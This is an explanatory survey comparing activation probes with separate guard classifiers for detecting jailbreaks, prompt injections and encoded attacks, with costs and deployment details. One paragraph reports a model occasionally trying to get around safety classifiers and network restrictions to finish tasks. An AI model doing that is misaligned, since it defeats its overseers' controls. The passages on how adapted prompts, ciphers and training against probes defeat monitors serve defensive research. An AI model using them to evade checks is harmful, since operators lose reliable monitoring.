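Llama Guard is far better than the probe at detecting plain harmful requests. The prompted Llama also beats the probe on these requests, which agrees with what Wang and colleagues found when they asked models directly. The probe catches twice as many jailbreaks as Llama Guard and about as many as the prompted Llama.

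The injection results are less useful for choosing between a probe and a separate classifier. Llama Guard's developers didn't train it to find injections, and its input format has no place for the tool descriptions that an agent receives. The prompted Llama's result depends heavily on the wording of its instructions. Across four versions of the instructions, it caught between 11% and 93% of hidden injections, but the version that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of the harmless prompts. The best usable version caught 46.0%, while the probe caught 68.2% at the same false positive rate.

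Fomin ran the guard models as released and didn't retrain them with datasets held out, so the table shows how well they do on this benchmark but not whether their performance drops as much on unfamiliar data as the probes' does. Two other text classifiers, which their developers had fine-tuned on collections of prompt injections, did badly on the benchmark. One missed 92% of the hidden injections, and the other caught nearly everything but flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts. A small text model trained on a narrow collection seems to generalize no better than a probe trained on similarly narrow data.

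### Reading the probe after a question

If a main model can recognize harm when asked, a developer could ask it to do so before applying the probe. Anthropic's 2025 suffix probe used such an instruction but did no better than a probe without it. The study's test set included disguises that were also in the training data, so it only partly tested how the probe handles unfamiliar prompts.

Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested the idea, which they called prompted probing, on GPT-4o in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. According to David and Fomin, the instruction improved detection on data unlike the training data, but the test covered only one closed model and fairly small changes within a single dataset.

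An instruction in the prompt can also change the main model's answer, and a developer who wants to avoid this by running the prompt twice pays for the second run. David and colleagues found a way around both problems, called a forked cache. While a language model processes text, it stores some intermediate results for each token in what is known as the key-value cache. Later tokens use these stored results in the attention step, so the model doesn't have to process the earlier text again. The fork works as follows:

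1. The main model processes the user's prompt and fills the cache as usual.
2. The serving software appends a short classification instruction after the prompt, in a separate role from the user's text.
3. The main model processes only the instruction's tokens, using the cache for everything before them.
4. The probe scores the activations of the instruction's last token.
5. The software deletes the instruction's entries from the cache, which returns it to the state it had at the end of the prompt.
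6. The main model writes its answer from there.

The instruction can't influence the answer, because none of it remains in the cache when the answer begins. David and Fomin say the output is identical to what the model would have written without the check.

The longest version of their instruction that names real classes has 29 tokens, about a quarter of the estimated length of Anthropic's. David and Fomin describe the method as needing no second forward pass, which is right for the prompt, but the 29 tokens do have to go through the network. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, they add $29/n$ to the computation needed to process it, or 2.9% at 1,000 tokens and 29% at 100. A separate classifier whose overhead is a share $s$ of the main model's computation adds the same amount when

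$$s \cdot n = 29, \qquad n = \frac{29}{s}$$

For Gemma 3 4B guarding Gemma 3 27B, $s$ is 12.5%, so the two are equal at 232 tokens. The separate model needs less computation on prompts shorter than that, while the forked cache has a growing advantage on longer ones. (This ignores the separate model's own instructions, which would lower the break-even point.)

The forked cache also makes a single-token probe less sensitive to typos, which rotate the activations at the end of the prompt. In David and colleagues' tests, a short generic suffix moved the scored token away from the typos and restored nearly all of the lost detection. Training the probe on text with typos recovered most of it without extra tokens, so a developer who worries only about typos doesn't need the fork.

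### What the instruction has to say

David and Fomin wrote several instructions of similar length to find out which part of an instruction helps. One states an unrelated fact about the ocean, and another asks the model to read the message carefully. Others ask it to classify the input, either with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" or with the labels "malicious" and "benign". They tested these on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B, using nine datasets with malicious prompts and holding out each in turn. They ranked the malicious prompts in every dataset against the same pool of harmless ones.

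The table gives the change in AUROC, in points, compared with a probe that scores the last token of the prompt without any suffix.

| Appended text | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Asking the model for a malicious-or-benign verdict improved detection in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. Averaged over each model's datasets, the gains reached about 4 points. On Llama, the average AUROC rose from 0.898 to 0.936, cutting the number of wrongly ranked pairs by more than a third. The gains were smallest on Qwen, where the probe already did well without the request for a verdict.

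Asking the model to sort the input makes malicious prompts easier to separate from harmless ones, even when the labels are "A" and "B" with no indication of what they stand for. These meaningless labels worked about as well as the real ones, and David and Fomin don't know why. The request might make any property of the input easier to detect, or safety training might lead the model to treat a request to classify as being about harm. David and Fomin suggest testing the same suffix on a property unrelated to safety.

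The real labels do matter at the strict thresholds a deployed system would use. These are the average shares of malicious prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate:

| Appended text | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 30% | 18% |
| Classify as A or B | 22% | 34% | 35% |
| Classify as malicious or benign | 51% | 35% | 42% |

On Llama, the meaningless labels made detection worse than no suffix, while the real ones raised it by 20 points, so a developer should name the classes. The exact gains are uncertain because detection at a single strict threshold is a noisy measure, but the real labels beat the meaningless ones on all nine datasets for both Llama and Gemma. Even with the best suffix, the probes missed about half or more of the malicious prompts. David and Fomin didn't run a separate guard model on the same test, so it is unclear how much better one would have done.

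They also tried the suffixes with probes that pool many tokens, like those in the Gemini study, and most combinations improved. Much of this improvement seems to come from having any extra text. Averaged over the 24 reported combinations of model, layer and pooling rule, the malicious-or-benign instruction raised the AUROC by 1.25 points and the fact about the ocean raised it by 0.9. So the case for a carefully worded instruction is much stronger for a probe that scores only one token. For a pooling probe, the gain over a plain probe is about one point, which may or may not be worth the extra tokens.

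To look for an explanation, the researchers computed the direction from the average harmless activation vector to the average malicious one for each source of malicious prompts. In Gemma without a suffix, these directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.18, or an angle of about 80 degrees, and a direction learned from some sources reached an AUROC of only 0.74 on a new one. With a classification suffix, the similarity rose to 0.90, or about 26 degrees, and the AUROC on a new source rose to about 0.93.

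This plausibly explains why the suffix helps on Gemma, but not the results on Llama. The directions transferred well on Llama without any suffix (an AUROC of 0.93), so by this explanation Llama should have gained little. David and Fomin write that its gain was among the smallest, but in their results it was 3.8 points, the largest of the three.

All of these prompts are single chat messages. Whether the suffix helps with long conversations or the records of an agent's tool use is an open question.

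### A hidden-state guard against thirteen attacks

Two other groups compared activation-based and text-based safeguards in 2026 and got very different results. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks and defenses, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested five defenses on two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The defenses included Llama Guard and Hidden State Guard, a small classifier that works on activations.

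The researchers measured what share of the otherwise successful attacks each defense stopped. Their table lists thirteen kinds of attack, and Hidden State Guard stopped at least 96% of each of eleven kinds on both models. It mostly missed the other two, an attack spread over several turns of conversation and one that uses languages other than English. Averaged over all thirteen, it stopped 88% on Mistral and 92% on Llama, while Llama Guard stopped 69% and 58%. The researchers' written summary doesn't match the table, because they write that Hidden State Guard reduced attack success to nearly zero for nine of eleven attacks.

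Hidden State Guard added 3.23 seconds per request and Llama Guard added 0.82, although a probe should add almost no time. Hidden State Guard is slow because it runs the prompt through an extra model with 7 billion parameters and classifies that model's hidden states, rather than using the main model's activations. It is therefore a separate classifier with a probe on top, and its latency doesn't show how much time a probe would add when applied to activations the main model has already computed.

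That still doesn't explain why Hidden State Guard took four times as long as Llama Guard, which also runs one extra model. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the additional classifier step, but a small classifier on stored activations should take far less than two seconds. Hidden State Guard used 5.9 gigabytes of memory, while 7 billion parameters at the usual two bytes each would need 14, so the researchers probably stored the model in a compressed format, which can slow it down. Llama Guard used 15.3 gigabytes, about what an uncompressed model with 8 billion parameters would need. If only Hidden State Guard was compressed, both the time and the memory figures depend more on the implementation than on the design.

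The detection figures are impressive, but the survey's test of false positives was easy. The researchers checked that the defenses didn't reduce accuracy on math and logic problems, which look nothing like an attack. They also plotted the activations of ordinary prompts and found them in a tight cluster, with the attacks in a clearly separate region. A classifier that flagged every prompt outside the ordinary cluster would do very well on such a test, so these results don't show whether Hidden State Guard detects harm or just unusual prompts. Such a classifier might also flag a novelist's unusual request or a programmer's long instructions, which is the weakness Wang and colleagues found in their probes.

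### A probe that adapted prompts defeat

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested safeguards against an attacker who knows which safeguard is in place and adapts prompts to it. Their main model was Vicuna 7B, an older open-weight model with weak safety training. The safeguards included a linear probe on a middle layer, another on an early layer, and a separate guard model with 8 billion parameters.

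| Safeguard | Plain harmful prompts blocked | Adapted prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, middle layer | 89% | 0% |
| Probe, early layer | 21% | 0% |
| Separate guard model | 98% | 96% |

The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts and none of 300 adapted ones. The highest score among the adapted prompts was −10.5, well below the threshold of −5.2. The attack had moved all of them into the range of scores the probe gives harmless text, so the failure was not due to a badly placed threshold.

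The researchers also pooled 800 prompts from attacks on all the safeguards and on the unprotected model. The middle-layer probe blocked 30 of them, and the guard model blocked 786. Most of the prompts had been written to defeat something other than this probe, so its failure can't be due only to attackers targeting it. The attacks produce text unlike the plain prompts that the probe handles well, and that difference alone seems to be enough to make it fail.

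The guard model's advantage was smaller under a second kind of attack. Under the first, 3% of attempts got a harmful answer past it, compared with 74% for the unprotected model. Under the second, 19% did, even though that attack tried only a thirtieth as many prompts. Testing with only the first attack would therefore have overstated how well the guard model resists attacks. The middle-layer probe gave almost no protection against either attack. Under the second, 21% of attempts succeeded with the probe and 22% without it.

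To check what their probes had learned, Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured how well each one separates harmful from harmless prompts in the same benchmark, and how well it separates two harmless collections. A probe that detected only harm would have an AUROC of about 0.5 on that pair.

| | Harmful and harmless prompts | Two harmless collections |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, middle layer | 0.933 | 0.792 |
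| Probe, early layer | 0.643 | 0.866 |

The early-layer probe mostly detects topic or style. The middle-layer probe does detect harm, but it also responds to the source of the text, which makes its threshold unreliable on new data. The researchers set it to flag about 1% of a general collection of instructions, but it flagged 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts. With either the probe or the guard model in place, the system failed to answer 26% of these harmless prompts, compared with 8% with no safeguard. The guard model's higher detection rate therefore didn't come from blocking more harmless prompts.

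On a second main model, Llama 2 7B, the probe blocked about half of the adapted prompts. The researchers found that these were for the requests where the attack had failed to find any prompt that got past the probe. Without the probe, the model would have given a harmful answer to only 1 of those 48, because Llama 2 refuses such requests on its own. A high block rate can therefore mean that a safeguard is stopping attacks that would have failed anyway.

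These experiments used small models and simple probes, and the attacker knew far more about the safeguards than a customer of a commercial service would. Anthropic's production system, with a much better probe and a classifier behind it, held up well against paid red-teamers. Alotaibi and Ahmed still show that a probe can have a good AUROC on plain prompts and be useless against an attack.

### When sharing a network helps

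A probe can also do better than a separate classifier on unfamiliar text. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) found that probes detected encoded harmful content better than models that only read the text.

There is good reason to expect this, because the main model may be able to decode requests that a smaller separate classifier can't. To answer a coded request usefully, the main model has to work out what it means, so some of its activations must carry that meaning. A probe on those activations could detect the harm without having seen the code in training. The gap between the two models' ability to decode a request is widest when somebody has fine-tuned the main model to use a private code, because no other model has learned it. Cunningham and colleagues had suggested a similar reason for the good results of their retrained last layer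 on disguised prompts.

Even if the main model decodes the text, the probe must read a layer and token where the decoded meaning is present, and it must have learned a direction that applies to encoded requests as well as plain ones. Experiments by Wang and colleagues show that the learned direction can fail even on plainly worded English requests.

The survey by Xu and colleagues has a related result that is hard to interpret. On attacks that use encoded text, Hidden State Guard stopped every attempt on both main models, while Llama Guard stopped 90% on Mistral and 22% on Llama. The 22% is consistent with stopping only 9 of 41 attempts. On attacks in other languages, Llama Guard did better, stopping 87% and 72%, compared with 20% and 49% for Hidden State Guard. Hidden State Guard runs its own 7B model, so it can't have benefited from the main model's ability to interpret the text. It may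 simply have flagged the encoded text because it was unusual.

The probe's advantage also depends on the separate classifier being unable to decode the text. A classifier nearly as capable as the main model can decode most of what the main model can, except for codes that only the main model has learned. Sharing a network therefore helps most when the alternative is a small text classifier. A developer can compare the two models' decoding ability by giving both the same encoded requests.

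## What decides the choice in deployment

The comparisons so far apply only to developers who can use either design, and many can't. A company that builds a product on Claude or Gemini through an API (the interface for sending text to a hosted model) receives text but no activations, so only the provider can run a probe on that model. The company can still run a separate classifier on its users' prompts and the model's answers, and it will need one to enforce rules of its own, such as a bank's rule that its chatbot must not recommend investments.

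The company could also run each conversation through an open-weight model and train a probe on that model's activations, as Hidden State Guard does. With Gemma 3 4B as the extra model, this takes about 6.4 billion operations per token for the forward pass and about 5,000 for a one-layer probe. It therefore needs as much compute as a separate classifier, and it loses the probe's main advantage on disguised requests because the activations no longer come from the main model.

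The provider's safeguards also apply to API customers. When Claude Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, some of Anthropic's own interfaces pass it to an Opus model. According to Natural20's *mythos 5 just got released*, an API customer gets a blocked response instead, unless it has built its own fallback.

Model providers and companies that host an open-weight model on their own servers have access to the activations, so they can use either a probe or a separate classifier. Their choice depends on the delay each method adds and the engineering and upkeep it needs.

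### Delay

According to Cunningham and colleagues, a plain probe or a small separate model running in parallel can check prompts without delaying the answer. An appended instruction can delay it, and so can the retrained last layer, because it also uses an appended instruction.

In a cascade, only the escalated requests wait, so the average delay can be misleading. Suppose the main model takes 20 milliseconds per token and processes a short appended instruction in about the same time, because it can handle all the instruction's tokens at once. Every request then takes an extra 20 milliseconds. If a plain probe instead escalates 5.5% of requests to a model that takes 400 milliseconds to check each one, the average delay is $0.055 \times 400 = 22$ milliseconds, but about one request in 18 waits 400 milliseconds and the rest don't wait at all.

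When checking answers, a separate model lags behind a probe by at least one forward pass. If that pass takes 5 milliseconds, the developer can delay each token by that long without users noticing. The lag is longer if the classifier checks the answer in batches, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. At 50 tokens per second, a batch of 50 tokens takes a second to generate, so the system must either delay the text by up to a second or show some of it unchecked.

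Attention probes might seem too slow for this, because each new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones. Kramár and colleagues show that the software doesn't have to recompute them. With $q_n$ for the importance of token $n$ and $v_n$ for its value, it can keep two running sums:

$$N_n = N_{n-1} + e^{q_n} v_n, \qquad D_n = D_{n-1} + e^{q_n}, \qquad \text{score}_n = \frac{N_n}{D_n}$$

If the first token has an importance of 0 and a value of −2, the sums are −2 and 1, and the score is −2. A second token with an importance of 2 and a value of +4 adds 29.6 to the first sum and 7.4 to the second, raising the score to about 3.3. Each update takes the same small amount of computation however long the conversation is.

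### When the main model changes

A probe's weights apply to the activations of one particular model. If a new model has activation vectors of a different length, the old probe can't run on it. If the developer has only trained the same model further, the probe still runs, but its scores may no longer mean the same thing. A separate classifier has neither problem, and one copy can guard several models.

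*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a September paper from researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, shows how badly further training can affect a probe when the training works against it. The researchers used a probe's score as a training signal to make three open-weight models less harmful or more honest. With $z_t$ for the probe's score on token $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens, they minimized

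$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(0,\, 1 + z_t) + \beta\, L_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term is zero once every token scores −1 or lower, which is well on the harmless side. The second penalizes the model for changing its original behavior on ordinary requests.

When the researchers kept the probe fixed, the first term fell to zero but the models still gave harmful answers. Training had shifted the activations of harmful and harmless answers in the same direction, until both were on the harmless side of the probe's threshold. For example, if harmful answers score +2 and harmless ones −2, and training lowers every score by 3, the scores become −1 and −5. A threshold of 0 then catches nothing, although a threshold of −3 would still separate the two groups.

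When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, the models did become less harmful and more honest. The probe's weights rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training, so moving the original probe's threshold might not have been enough to make it work again. But a new linear probe trained on the changed model worked about as well as one trained on the original model. The table gives the AUROC of these new probes.

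| | Mistral 7B, harmfulness | Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | Qwen3 14B, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Trained against one linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Trained against a set of non-linear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

After an update to the main model, a developer can therefore run the old probe on a fixed set of labeled examples. If the scores for harmful and harmless examples have shifted together, a new threshold may be enough. If the two sets of scores now overlap, the probe needs retraining, and these results suggest that retraining will work.

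This is only suggestive for production systems, because the models are small and the researchers report AUROC rather than detection at a strict threshold. An ordinary update doesn't train the model against the probe, so it may change the probe's scores much less, but the researchers don't test an ordinary update.

A developer could also create such pressure by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, in internal use, the model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions to finish a user's task. These attempts and a rarer kind of misbehavior together occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If training rewarded finished tasks regardless of how the model finished them, it could also reward activations that a probe doesn't flag or wording that a separate classifier misses.

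Retraining a probe for a new model takes little computation, because the developer can reuse the labeled conversations and only has to run them through that model. For 10 million tokens and a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, this takes about $5 \times 10^{17}$ operations, or some 20 minutes on one chip that performs 400 trillion per second. Testing is the larger expense, especially if a new version needs its own bounty program, and a developer who trains one probe per model has more versions to test. Keeping the same separate classifier avoids some of that work, though a new main model may write answers unlike those the classifier has handled before.

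### Storing and moving activations

Developers disagree about whether to save activations for training probes. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing them on disk, which lets them try many probe designs without running Gemini again. They train the probes on a small set of Google's AI chips and evaluate them on ordinary processors. Anthropic's researchers recompute the activations every time. Kramár and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of layers. In Gemma 3 27B, for example, activations for 10 million tokens take up about 108 gigabytes for one layer and 6.7 terabytes for all 62, at two bytes per number.

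In deployment, the software can avoid moving most of these numbers. A linear probe on all layers is a sum with one part for each layer:

$$s = b + \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l \cdot h_l$$

If a large model runs on several chips, each chip can compute its own layers' part of a linear probe's score and pass on a single number. For Gemma 3 27B, at most 62 numbers per token would then have to leave the chips, instead of 333,312. This doesn't work for a non-linear probe that mixes layers.

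Engineers have to build probes into the serving software while keeping it fast and reliable for every user. Kramár and colleagues thank 15 people by name for their work on adding probes to production Gemini. That doesn't show that probes take more engineering than separate classifiers, which need their own servers and maintenance. But for a company with modest traffic, the engineers' salaries could easily exceed what probes save on computation.

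### Changing the rules and explaining a flag

A prompted separate model is the quickest to change, because the developer only has to edit its instructions. These edits may help less than developers hope, since the wordings that Kramár and colleagues tried mostly traded off false flags against missed attacks. To update a fine-tuned classifier or a probe, the developer has to produce new labeled data and retrain it, but doesn't have to change the main model.

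The rules for what to block can matter more than the choice between a probe and a separate classifier. For Opus 5, Anthropic kept the cyber classifier from Fable 5 but stopped blocking searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers need in order to fix their own software. It still blocks the same searches in compiled programs, which attackers use more. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the rate at which safety classifiers triggered on FrontierBench, a capability benchmark, fell from 42% to 5%. The new rule may not account for the whole drop, but a drop that size affects ordinary users more than any difference between a good probe and a good separate classifier in the earlier experiments would.

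When a person reviews a flagged conversation, a probe can show which words scored highest but not why. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that one model, after the training described above, answered a request about bombs with a harmless dessert recipe, and a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". A reviewer who saw the highlighted word would recognize the mistake at once, but an automated system that used the highest token score might well have blocked the recipe.

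A separate model can identify the rule that a conversation breaks if the developer has it write more than a score. OpenAI's reasoning monitor, for example, assigns an answer to a category of threat, while Anthropic's fine-tuned classifiers return only a number, as a probe does. A written explanation can be wrong about why the model reached its verdict, so a reviewer should still check the conversation.

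### What the developers say they run

The table lists what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have disclosed about some of the systems they run in 2026.

| Main model | Risks | Screening | What happens after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber | Probes | Monitoring, with access limited to vetted partners |
| Claude Fable 5 | Cyber, biology, chemistry, distillation, building advanced AI | Classifiers | An Opus model answers, or the API blocks the request |
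| Claude Opus 5 | Cyber | Probe, then a separate model | The two verdicts together decide whether to block |
| GPT-6 Astra | Biology, chemistry, cyber | Probes and a topic classifier, then a reasoning model | The reasoning model can block the answer |
| Gemini | Cyber | Probes | Not disclosed |

Anthropic gives the clearest description for Opus 5, where a probe screens all traffic for harmful cyber use and a separate model checks whatever the probe flags. This setup has the same structure as the system Anthropic described in January for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The training data includes attacks from automated red-teamers and gives extra weight to long agentic tasks, because these could enable widespread abuse. Anthropic says Fable 5's cyber classifier also applies to Opus 5. The separate model could have carried over unchanged, while the probe presumably needed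 retraining, but Anthropic doesn't say so.

Anthropic lists "real-time classifier guards" among Opus 5's protections against chemical and biological weapons. The phrase could mean a probe, a separate model or both. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists the same protections for a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, but doesn't specify which of these the guards are.

Fable 5's classifiers cover a wider range of subjects. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, cutting-edge AI development, and distillation (using Claude's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic acknowledged at the launch that it had deliberately made these safeguards cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. According to Natural20, less than 5% of sessions fall back to an Opus model. If a session has 20 exchanges and each is equally likely to trigger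 the fallback, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.26% of exchanges, five times the 0.05% that the January system would have refused. A developer can tolerate the higher rate more easily when the user still gets an answer from a slightly weaker model.

Mythos Preview, an earlier model, used probes differently. Its safeguards combined probes for monitoring with access limited to vetted partners, according to hugobowne's *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber section of the model's system card. Restricting access helps when attackers and defenders send identical requests, which neither kind of classifier can tell apart. Anthropic applies the same idea to Opus 5 through its Cyber Verification Program, which removes some blocks for approved security researchers.

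OpenAI's probes for Astra also escalate to a separate model. For Gemini, the only indication is a statement by Kramár and colleagues that a system can respond to a high score with "a misuse mitigation", which could mean a refusal, a second check or something else.
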